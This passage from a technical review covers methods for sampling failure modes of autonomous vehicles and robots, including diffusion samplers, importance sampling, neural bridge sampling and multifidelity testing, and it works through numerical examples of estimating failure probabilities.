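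In the follow-up study *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) explain why the researchers needed four models. They first tried to train one model for all directions, but failures from the north quickly dominated the training data, and the model overlooked failure modes from the other directions.

Even a perfect sampler would have returned mostly failures involving a vehicle from the north. If vehicles came from each direction equally often, the rates from direct sampling imply that 87 per cent of failures would involve a vehicle from the north and about one in 600 a vehicle from the south. A sample of 1,000 failures would have about a 19 per cent chance of containing no southern failures at all. Sampling failures in proportion to their probability therefore doesn't guarantee that every mode appears. A tester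 who wants to see rare modes can divide the starting situations into groups and sample each separately, as the researchers did, but this works only for differences the tester already knows about.

The follow-up study also replaced the 1,000-step diffusion model with one that needs a single step. This cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds, fast enough for a car to use while planning its route. For vehicles from the north, the failure rate rose from 0.5 to 2.3 per cent, but coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20. Coverage also fell for the other three directions, though by less.

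### How a threshold can lead the search astray

Diffusion-based sampling works towards failures by repeatedly keeping the runs that came closest to failing. This can discard a failure mode early if its runs look safe until just before they fail. The problem is well documented for subset simulation, an older method that also lowers a threshold in stages. At each stage, it typically keeps the 10 per cent of runs nearest to failure and explores around them with Markov chains.

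Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed examples that mislead the method. In one, a system with two normally distributed disturbances fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first kind accounts for 99 per cent of the failure probability. But the score for closeness to failure improves slowly as the first disturbance grows to 3.5 and quickly after that. For the second disturbance, it improves quickly up to 2 and then slowly. A run with a second disturbance of 2 therefore gets a better score than a run with a first disturbance of 3.4, even though the first disturbance is much closer to its threshold.

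In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran subset simulation on this example 100 times with 500 samples per stage, and 77 of those runs never reached the area around the most likely failure. Their alternative divides the space of disturbances into regions during the search and keeps the best samples in each region, so one promising direction can't displace all the others.

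These experiments didn't involve diffusion models, but the thresholds work in a similar way. The intersection study's setting, $\alpha = 0.1$, is as strict as the one that failed in 77 runs. The original diffusion study used 0.3 and 0.5, which keep more of the early runs, so a slow-starting failure mode is more likely to survive. A tester can check for new kinds of failure by repeating the training with a larger $\alpha$ or a different measure of distance from failure. Changing only the random seed is a weaker check, because a misleading measure can steer most of the repeats in the same wrong direction.

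## Estimating how probable each failure mode is

A good sample of failures shows how common each failure mode is compared with the others, but not how often the system fails. A mode that accounts for half of all failures could occur once a day or once a century. Basic adaptive stress testing doesn't measure how often the system fails either, although it returns a number that readers can easily mistake for a failure rate.

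### Density is not probability

That number is the density $p(x)$ of the failing run. A density is probability per unit of volume, so the tester has to add it up over a region to get a probability. Suppose a run has 50 independent disturbances, each from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if their sum is more than three times its standard deviation. The probability of failure is 0.00135, or about one run in 740. The most likely failing run has a density of about 1.2 × 10⁻²². Anyone who mistook that density for the probability of failure would greatly underestimate the risk. Even the most likely run overall, in which every disturbance is zero, has a density of only 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰.

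The density also depends on the unit of measurement. If the 50 disturbances are distances and the tester converts them from metres to centimetres, the density falls by a factor of 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, while the risk stays the same.

Lipkis and Agogino warn that such values, reported without context, can make the risk seem exceptionally low. Comparing two densities helps only a little, because the higher peak can belong to the less probable mode, as in the earlier example with a backup controller. Densities for runs of different lengths also have different units, so their ratio has no clear meaning.

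### Weighting draws from a shifted distribution

Lipkis and Agogino use the failures from a search as the starting point for importance sampling, which draws from a distribution with more failures and then corrects for the excess. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the disturbances $x$ lead to failure and 0 if they don't. The probability of failure is the average of $f$ under the true density $p$. Multiplying and dividing by another density $q$ gives

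$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where the tester draws the $x_i$ from $q$. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ is positive wherever a failure is possible.

The simplest $q$ is the original distribution shifted so that its centre is a known failure. For a standard normal distribution shifted by 3, the weight is

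$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}} = e^{4.5-3x}.$$

A draw of 3.1 has a weight of $e^{-4.8} \approx 0.008$. The shift makes draws near 3.1 about 120 times too common, and the weight corrects for this. If the system fails above 3, half of the draws are failures, compared with one in 740 under direct sampling. Estimating the probability to within a standard error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 340 draws instead of 74,000.

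The ideal $q$ is the failure distribution itself. Every draw would then be a failure with a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would be enough. However, the tester would need to know $P_{\text{fail}}$ to calculate that weight. The most likely failure is the peak of this distribution, so it is a sensible centre for the shift.

A shifted distribution can produce enormous weights where it has little density of its own. With the shift by 3, a draw of −3.2 has a weight of about 1.3 million. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed mixing the original distribution back in:

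$$q(x) = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,q_0(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Here $q_0$ is the shifted distribution, and Hesterberg generally sets $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipkis and Agogino also use a mixture, but choose between the original and shifted distributions at every time step, with $\lambda = 0.05$. This limits the weight to 20 at each step, but the weights multiply across steps, so the limit over ten steps is 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, which offers little protection. Choosing once for the whole run would keep the limit at 20.

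### Sampling several modes

If the search has found several failures, the tester can build a shifted distribution around each. For each run, the tester then has to pick one of these distributions at random and use it throughout. Suppose an aircraft misses the runway if ten gusts in a row push it left or ten in a row push it right. Averaging the two sequences gives no push. If the tester instead chooses left or right at random for each gust, the pushes mostly cancel, and all ten point the same way in only one run in 512.

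The weight must still account for every distribution that could have produced the run. With $k$ equally likely choices $q_1, \dots, q_k$, it is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j(x)}.$$

Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that dividing by only the density a run came from gives a noisier estimate. To estimate each mode's probability, the tester sorts the failures into modes, adds up the weights in each mode, and divides each sum by the total number of runs. In the example with thresholds at 3 and −3.2, the two estimates would approach 0.00135 and 0.00069.

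### The runway experiment

Lipkis and Agogino tested importance resampling on a landing problem simple enough to have an exact answer. The aircraft starts off the centre line by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, and in each of ten steps a gust moves it sideways by a random amount with standard deviation 0.03. The run fails if the aircraft arrives more than 1 unit to either side of the centre line. The aircraft makes no corrections, so its final position has a variance of 0.1² + 10 × 0.03² = 0.019, and the limits are about 7.25 standard deviations away. The probability of failure is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, half of it on each side, so direct sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs to find one failure. The likeliest failing run has a density of about 2.6, so in this problem reading the density as a probability would enormously overstate the risk.

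The researchers trained a policy that covers many starting positions for 25,000 episodes, then resampled 10 million episodes around it. They estimated the probability of failure at 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard deviation of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is 19 per cent too low, which is well within one standard deviation. Direct sampling would need more than a million times as many runs for similar precision.

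However, the stated error is too small. The method shifts the gusts but draws the starting positions from their natural distribution. In the most likely failures, the aircraft starts 0.53 units off the centre line, which is more than five standard deviations out. Only one or two of 10 million draws start that far out, so a handful of runs determines the estimate. For this simple system, the true standard error is at least about 1.3 × 10⁻¹², roughly nine times the stated one. Shifting the starting positions as well and including them in the weights would remove this problem.

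The total also doesn't show that the policy covered both sides of the runway. If the policy had missed one side, the estimate should have been near 2.01 × 10⁻¹³, less than one stated standard deviation below the actual result. The policy did find both failures, but the researchers give no separate probability for each.

The same researchers later replaced importance sampling because they found it too unstable. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) start a Markov chain at the most likely failure and estimate the logarithm of the failure probability by adding up small changes along a continuous path from the original distribution to the failure distribution. In a test with a drone losing altitude, the true log-probability was −25.34 and the estimate was −25.48, with a standard error of 0.58, from about 10 million trials. That error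 is equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in the probability in either direction, which is easier to interpret than an interval that includes zero. Over 1,000 repeats, the estimates were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average. The drone could fail in only one way, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when there are several failure modes.

### Why a missing mode goes unnoticed

Every failure adds a positive amount to the estimate, so the estimate is too low if the draws miss a failure mode. The standard error doesn't reflect this error, because the tester calculates it from the same draws.

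In the two-sided example, suppose the tester knows only about the failure at 3 and makes 10,000 draws from the distribution shifted there. The estimate will be close to 0.00135, with an estimated standard error of about 2 per cent, but it will be 34 per cent below the true probability of 0.00204. The method is still correct on average, because about one draw in 3.5 billion lands below −3.2 and has a weight of more than a million. Including these rare draws, the true standard error is about 0.58, roughly 23,000 times the estimated one. Another common check, the effective sample size, falls when a few large weights dominate, but here it would be about 2,300 for the failures and would not reveal the problem.

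Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result for a normal disturbance with two failure regions. They also show it in a test with two disturbances, where a cross-entropy search that used a single normal distribution found only one of two important regions. Its estimates were about 50 per cent too low, although its stated error was mostly below 5 per cent.

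Repeating an estimate may not reveal that it misses a failure mode. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) ran each method ten times with 50,000 samples on a pendulum that can fall to the left or right. The cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction, so its estimates were 54 per cent too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. Their own method's estimates were 4 per cent too low, with a spread of 6 points. This method uses a neural network to choose the distribution of each disturbance from the current state, so it can push the pendulum further in whichever direction the pendulum already leans, and one network can cover both modes.

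Mixing in the original distribution gives a tester some chance of noticing a missing mode. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in the two-sided example, 10,000 draws have about an even chance of including a failure below −3.2, and one such failure would raise the estimate from 0.00135 to about 0.00235. After seeing a jump like this, the tester would know to search that region. But the original distribution would almost never produce a failure from a mode with a probability of 10⁻¹². An incompletely trained policy also makes the estimate too low, and Lipkis and Agogino advise checking that training has converged before trusting it.

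### Neural bridge sampling

Instead of jumping straight to known failures, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, move towards them through a series of intermediate distributions. The density at stage $k$ is proportional to

$$\rho_k(x) = p(x)\,e^{-\beta_k \Delta(x)},$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is again the run's distance from failure. At the first stage, $\beta_0 = 0$ and the distribution is the original one. As $\beta_k$ grows, safe runs count for less and less. If $Z_k$ is the total of $\rho_k$ over all runs, then

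$$P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0} \times \frac{Z_2}{Z_1} \times \dots \times \frac{Z_K}{Z_{K-1}} \times (\text{share of runs at stage } K \text{ that fail}).$$

Each ratio is large enough to estimate from a moderate number of runs. Six ratios of 0.1, for example, multiply to one in a million.

At each stage, the algorithm copies the more promising runs and moves them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using gradients from the simulator. It then estimates the ratio from samples on both sides of the step:

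$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\text{average of } \sqrt{\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}} \text{ over samples from stage } k-1}{\text{average of } \sqrt{\rho_{k-1}/\rho_k} \text{ over samples from stage } k}.$$

This works best when neighbouring distributions overlap. The researchers therefore train a normalizing flow, a neural network that can be reversed exactly, to reshape the distribution at each stage to be close to a standard normal. This increases the overlap without changing the ratios.

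Sinha and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling and with multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation. For each problem, every method was allowed the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table gives the typical error over ten trials as a percentage of the true probability, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| Problem | Probability of failure | Direct sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
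|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two failure corners | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing policy 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing policy 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The first problem is the two-corner toy example that later researchers used to test diffusion models. Missing a corner in even one of the ten trials would have raised the typical error to about 16 per cent, so neural bridge sampling must have reached both corners every time. The racing results are weaker evidence because they show only how much the trials varied, which would not reveal a failure mode that every trial missed.

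Importance resampling needs a failure to start from, a simulator that accepts chosen disturbances, and a known density for those disturbances. Neural bridge sampling can start without a failure, but it needs gradients or a second model that approximates them, as in the racing test. The experiments don't show which method is more accurate, since the runway failure is millions of times rarer than anything in the table. In theory, the work neural bridge sampling needs to reach a given accuracy grows with the square of the logarithm of the failure probability. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² would therefore take four times as much work as estimating one of 10⁻⁶, compared with a million times as much for direct sampling. This assumes that the Markov chains explore each stage thoroughly, which is hard to ensure when modes are far apart.

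Sinha and colleagues also plotted the failures and found two distinct modes for one racing policy and a single mode for the other, but they didn't estimate the modes' probabilities. If the modes appear in the final sample in proportion to their probabilities, a tester can estimate each mode's probability by multiplying $P_{\text{fail}}$ by that mode's share of the failures.

### What a tester can report

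A probability for each mode is the most useful result, but estimating it requires enough samples from every mode and a reliable way to sort failures into modes. The tester should describe the sum of these probabilities as the probability of the known modes, since others may exist. Apart from sampling error, this sum is a lower limit on the overall probability of failure.

The tester needs an upper bound on the risk from unknown modes. If $n$ direct simulations contain no failures, the probability of failure is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. Ten million safe runs would give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷. For the runway, that bound is correct but about 750,000 times the true probability.

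Importance sampling can tighten such a bound when failures are not too rare. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a mixture with the original distribution to limit the weights to $W$. If $\bar Z$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the weighted failures in $n$ runs, then with confidence $1-\beta$,

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

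For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from direct sampling. The bound holds even if the search missed a failure mode. But at 95 per cent confidence, its last term alone is about $8.6W/n$, so for extremely rare failures the bound is looser than $3/n$.

Lowering the upper bound much further requires an assumption about the system. Arief and colleagues assume that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme also causes one. Each safe run then shows that every milder set is safe too, and the tester can use the probability of the remaining sets as an upper bound on the probability of failure. The assumption fails for the backup controller described earlier, which takes over only when the disturbance is large.

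If the disturbance model is mostly guesswork, the tester may only be able to justify a list of failures, without probabilities. Raising the standard deviation of the runway gusts from 0.03 to 0.04 would make failure about 1,400 times as likely, but the aircraft would still miss the runway in the same two ways. The tester can show this sensitivity without new simulations by recalculating the weights with a different $p$, as long as the existing draws include the failures that matter under the new model.

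## Finding different failures when each test is expensive

The samplers and estimators described so far use between tens of thousands and millions of simulations. Few testers can run a detailed simulator that many times, let alone a real vehicle. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested a motion planner in a simulator with realistic graphics and physics, and completed about 70 runs on average in six hours of computing. Physical tests are even scarcer. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports eight track runs of two tests that a car had failed in simulation. The car drove unsafely in five of those runs.

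One way to save money is to search for failures in a cheap simulator and repeat only those failures on the target system, the expensive one whose failures matter. However, the two systems often give different results. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran a small physical car and a simulated copy of it on the same course. A camera-based driving network left the road in all five simulated runs but in none of the five real ones. A LiDAR-based system passed all eight simulated runs but failed four of the eight real ones. It passed all eight real runs when given the exact positions of the obstacles, so the fault was in perception, and the simulation had not revealed it. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call simulated failures that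 never occur in reality false alarms, and describe faults missed in simulation as a source of false confidence.

Two simulators can give the same outcome in most scenarios and still differ on which ones fail, because most scenarios are safe in both. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in a simulator that needs little compute and in a detailed one. The outcomes matched in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for the other. But of the scenarios that failed in one simulator, only about 6 to 25 per cent also failed in the other, depending on the driving system and the direction of the comparison.

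### Adapting a failure from a cheap simulator

A failure that disappears in the detailed simulator may still be close to one that occurs there. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses the backward algorithm, which is also the second phase of Go-Explore, to search for that nearby failure.

Salimans and Chen (2018) developed the algorithm in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* and explained why it saves work. Suppose a learner has to choose correctly between two actions $N$ times in a row, and one mistake ends the run. Random choices from the beginning succeed about once in $2^N$ attempts. Working backwards from the end leaves only one new choice to learn at each stage, so the work grows roughly with $N^2$. For 20 choices, it takes hundreds of steps instead of about a million.

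Koren and colleagues apply the idea as follows:

1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Convert the disturbances for the detailed simulator. If its time steps are a fifth as long, for example, repeat each disturbance five times.
3. Start the detailed simulator 10 steps before the end of the converted run, and train a neural network to cause a failure from there.
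4. When a batch of training runs contains a failure, move the start back by four steps and continue training. If the network reaches a set limit without causing one, move the start back anyway.
5. If five moves in a row bring no failure, discard the original as a false alarm.

The network's disturbances vary at random during training, so they can depart from the original sequence where the two simulators differ. Rejecting a false alarm takes fairly little simulation time, because the early training runs cover only the last part of the scenario.

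The researchers tested this on the crosswalk scenario, using pairs of simulators that differed in one respect. The table shows how many simulator steps each method took to find a failure.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Same, starting from the network trained cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
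| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No tracking of the pedestrian over time | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Much simpler perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The backward algorithm needed between 5 and 44 per cent of the detailed steps that direct search did, but it also used simplified steps. Whether it saves computing time overall depends on how long those take. In the tracking test, the algorithm without a pretrained network saved 26,200 detailed steps but used 112,000 simplified ones, so it saves time only if a simplified step takes less than about 23 per cent as long as a detailed one. With the much simpler perception, it would have saved time even if both kinds of step took equally long.

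Koren and colleagues also connected the method to DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, where it found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

Starting from the network trained with little compute was the fastest option when it worked, but in other trials it found no failure even though training from scratch did. The researchers suspect that the network was already limited to a narrow range of disturbances and no longer explored enough. They recommend starting from this network and training from scratch if that finds no failure.

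In all four comparisons, the failures were also more likely under the disturbance model than those found by direct search. But, as in Go-Explore, the algorithm tends to stay in the failure mode where it started. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search is biased towards failures that exist in the low-fidelity simulator and may miss those with no close counterpart there. A tester who wants several failure modes must first find them in the low-fidelity simulator, for instance with an archive, and then run a separate backward search from each in the high-fidelity simulator.

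Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, pass information in both directions between a simple simulator and a detailed one. Their search returns to the simple simulator when it reaches unfamiliar states, and uses results from the detailed one to correct the simple one. Once the search has converged on a failure, it lowers the reward at the step where the best action is furthest ahead of the second best, which pushes it towards other routes. Early on, it found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in the detailed simulator alone, but the advantage disappeared as both searches converged. The test was a chase on a four-by-four grid. The method stores a separate estimate for every state and action, so it would need major changes to handle continuous disturbances.

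### Choosing tests with two systems

In August 2026, Parashar and colleagues, at MIT and NVIDIA, proposed a method that uses the cheap system only as a guide. Instead of adapting particular failures, it chooses which scenarios deserve a test on the target system:

1. Test a few random scenarios on the target system, and train a neural network to predict the severity of the result from the scenario.
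2. Score the available scenarios by how much they would extend the region already explored, and keep those with the highest scores.
3. Estimate the severity of each by combining the network's predictions with cheap results, and keep the scenarios above the failure threshold.
4. Sort these into as many clusters as the next batch has tests, and test the scenario nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Retrain the network and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

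The severity estimate in step 3 uses scenarios in a neighbourhood of the candidate $x$. For $n$ of them, the method has both the network's prediction $\hat y_r$ and the cheap result $y_s$. For another $k$, it has only cheap results. The estimate is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat y_r^{\,i} - \beta y_s^{\,i}\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta y_s^{\,j}, \qquad \beta = \frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_r, Y_s)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_s)}.$$

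Suppose the network predicts an average severity of 0.5 for the first group. The faster system gives an average of 0.6 for the same scenarios and 0.8 for the second group, so the first group seems milder than the neighbourhood as a whole. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. If the faster system's results are unrelated to the network's predictions, $\beta$ is zero and the method does not use the faster system.

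*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this correction to estimate a system's average performance, but with real test results where Parashar and colleagues use a network's predictions. Using predictions lets Parashar and colleagues score scenarios that nobody has tested on the target system, but the correction then cannot remove the network's errors. They acknowledge that the predictions may be biased because the network learns from deliberately chosen tests.

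The exploration score in step 2 starts by sorting the tested scenarios into groups. Let $Z$ be the group to which a candidate belongs, with "new" as one of the options, and let $R$ record whether testing it would reveal a new region. The score is their mutual information,

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. A candidate scores highly if it is hard to assign to a group and $R$ would help settle the question. A candidate in the middle of a well-tested group scores low.

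The formulas in Parashar and colleagues' paper favour scenarios just outside the explored region, although the paper describes the score as favouring those far from the tested ones. The score can never exceed $H(Z)$, the uncertainty about which group a candidate belongs to, and this is small for a very distant candidate because it almost certainly belongs to a new group. With a single group whose spread is 1, a candidate at distance 2 from the centre has an 88 per cent probability of being new and can score up to 0.53 bits. At distance 4, the probability rises to 99.97 per cent and the maximum score falls to 0.004 bits. The search therefore tends to expand outwards in stages and may be slow to reach an isolated failure mode.

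The method applies the exploration filter before it evaluates severity, so it may never test a very likely failure in a well-explored region. The network learns from a batch only after all its tests have run, so without the clustering in step 4, a whole batch could consist of nearly identical scenarios.

### Four tasks

The researchers applied the method to four pairs of systems.

| Task | Cheap system | Target system | Tests on the target system |
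|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (nuPlan) | Playback, in which the planner's decisions do not move the car | Simulation in which they do | 20 random, 150 chosen |
| Robot arm lifting a can (SIMPLER) | Simulator | Simulator with different visual settings | 10 random, 60 chosen |
| Four-legged robot following speed commands | Simulation | Real Unitree Go2 robot | 10 random, 20 chosen |
| Detecting vehicles (KITTI) | Synthetic copies of driving videos | Real recordings | Not stated |

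On nuPlan, a test counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.3 seconds. The method's failure rate was 32 per cent, compared with at most 23 per cent for choosing tests at random. Without the exploration score, the method kept choosing the same failures.

For the robot arm, each result is either success or failure, which gives the network little to learn from. The version without the exploration score did no better than random choice, because it depended on the few failures in the initial tests. The full method found two main failure modes, with the camera shifted to the left or to the right. Visual clutter was the most common cause of failure. The full method also found scenarios in which the arm lifted the can in the faster simulator but not in the target one. A search limited to scenarios that failed in the faster simulator would have missed these.

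The four-legged robot is the only physical system tested. Parashar and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS), a method from the driverless-car company Waymo. About 60 per cent of the new method's tests were failures, against 50 per cent for BAMS, which is within the variation between the two repeats. The difference was clearer for the most severe failures, at 20 per cent against none. Many of these failures may reflect the test area more than the robot. In the examples the paper describes, the robot's obstacle avoidance stopped it when it came close to the cardboard boxes around the area. The simulated robot also used a different controller from the real one.

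### Spreading tests out or collecting failures

With a fixed budget, a tester must choose between trying unfamiliar scenarios, many of which will be safe, and testing near known failures, which finds more failures but fewer kinds. Parashar and colleagues measured this trade-off on the KITTI perception task by removing parts of their method. They measured coverage with their pairwise-distance score, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

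| Version | Share of tests that failed | Share with severe failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration score only | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Full method | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| No clustering | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| No exploration score | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

In 100 tests, the version with neither part would find about 32 failures in a narrow region, exploration alone would find 11 that are widely spread, and the full method would find 24. The full method would find a quarter fewer failures than the version with neither part, but with 63 per cent more coverage. Exploration alone would find less than half as many failures as the full method, with only 17 per cent more coverage, so the full method is a sensible compromise for most testers.

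Clustering is the better part to add first. By itself, it raised coverage from 0.48 to 0.60 and barely reduced the failure share. The exploration score alone raised coverage to 0.58 and reduced the failure share to 0.22. The two parts work much better together. The shares of severe failures differ by only one or two tests in a hundred, which is too little to rank the versions.

Running more random tests at the start is another way to increase variety. On nuPlan, starting with 50 random tests instead of 5 raised coverage from 0.58 to 1.10 and the failure share from 0.27 to 0.30. Parashar and colleagues do not make clear whether the initial tests counted towards the budget of 100, so some of the gain may come from extra testing. Even so, the result gives no reason to keep the random stage as short as possible.

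Careful selection matters most when only a few tests can be run. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of a language-model agent that handles airline bookings, and weighted each failure by its consequences. With 50 trials, their adaptive method reached 86 per cent of the highest possible weighted total, compared with 25 per cent for spreading trials evenly. With 700 trials, the adaptive method reached almost 100 per cent and even spreading reached 81 per cent. But the total counts every repeat of a failure in the same scenario, so part of the adaptive method's advantage comes from returning to known failures. The gain would probably be smaller if the goal were to find different failure modes.

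### When the cheap system helps

The value of cheap results depends on their correlation $\rho$ with results on the target system. In the formula that Luo and colleagues derive, the correction multiplies the variance of an estimate by

$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2.$$

With plenty of results from tests that take little compute, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by about 25 per cent, and a correlation of 0.15 reduces it by about 2 per cent. Halving the variance requires a correlation of about 0.71.

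Parashar and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 on KITTI and an average of about 0.15 in the failure regions of nuPlan. When they replaced the easily obtained results on KITTI with the same number of extra predictions from the network, the failure share fell from 0.24 to 0.14, while coverage hardly changed (0.78 against 0.79). This effect is larger than a 25 per cent cut in variance would suggest. The researchers attribute it to information about a scenario that the easily obtained results contain but the scenario's description leaves out, and that extra predictions cannot supply.

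On nuPlan, ignoring the playback system slightly raised the failure share, from 0.32 to 0.35. Coverage fell from 0.98 to 0.95, which is within the variation between runs. Playback therefore helped little there, probably because it does not show how the planner's decisions change the situation.

A tester can estimate the correlation by running the initial scenarios on both systems, but ten pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86 with ten pairs and from 0.07 to 0.77 with twenty. The estimate may also be too high if most of the initial scenarios are safe, because the two systems can give similar results for ordinary driving but different results for failures.

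*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) first tested BAMS on 44,911 recorded driving situations, with a budget equivalent to 50 full evaluations. A full evaluation used 32 simulated continuations of a situation, and a partial one used 5 of the same 32. BAMS fits a statistical model to the results and chooses the next evaluations to reduce uncertainty about the failure rate. When it ranked all the situations by risk, the top 5 per cent contained about 80 per cent of the near-accidents. Few testers will have a substitute that requires much less computation and matches the full evaluation this closely, since the partial evaluations here were samples of the full ones.

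Sorokin and colleagues run scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one, then train a classifier on the results to predict whether the two outcomes will match for a new scenario. Their search uses the fast simulator when the predicted probability of a match is above 0.8, and the detailed one otherwise. In the same search time, this method found more failures confirmed by the detailed simulator than a search that used only the detailed simulator.

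| Scenario | Failures, detailed simulator only | Failures, both simulators | Failure clusters covered, detailed only | Failure clusters covered, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 76 | 247 | 60% | 94% |
| Cut-in | 129 | 177 | 83% | 100% |
| Highway lane change | 16 | 44 | 77% | 88% |

The search times leave out the final confirmation runs and the paired runs for training, which took 7.4 hours for the first driving system. In the emergency-braking test, the failures covered more clusters than those from the detailed simulator alone, but were less evenly divided among them.

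Much of the advantage in the braking and lane-change tests probably comes from mixing the two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier. Compared with choosing between the simulators at random, using the classifier increased the number of failures found by only 17 per cent for one driving system and 22 per cent for the other.

The main risk is that a scenario passes in the simpler simulator, so testers never run it in the detailed one, where it would fail. When the researchers reran a sample of these passing scenarios in the detailed simulator, 20 per cent failed in the emergency-braking test and 16 per cent in the lane-change test. A tester can look for such missed failures by reserving some of the detailed runs for scenarios that passed in the simpler simulator.

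## Checking whether a reported set of failures is diverse

Most of the searches described so far come with a diversity score, but a high score can be misleading. The failures may differ only in details that don't affect the car, some may not be real, and the search may have missed whole failure modes. A reviewer can check for each of these problems, often without running a new search.

### Do varied tests lead to varied driving?

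Testers who measure variety in inputs such as road shapes assume that varied roads make a car drive in varied ways. Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2022) noted in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* that nobody seemed to have tested this assumption, and published a plan to test it.

The researchers planned to use about 97,000 simulated roads and two lane-keeping systems. One system follows rules and knows the exact shape of the road, while the other is a neural network that steers from camera images. The researchers would draw 100 random sets of roads at each of four sizes, from 10 roads to 100, score every set with 47 measures of road diversity, and compare these scores with the diversity of the driving. They would describe each drive with 20 numbers: the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the car's speed, acceleration, braking, steering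 and position in the lane.

Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026) published the results in June in an article of the same title. They reported a strong correlation between road diversity and driving diversity. They had extended the list to 53 measures, and the best one, a feature map that sorts roads into cells by their features, had a correlation of 0.95.

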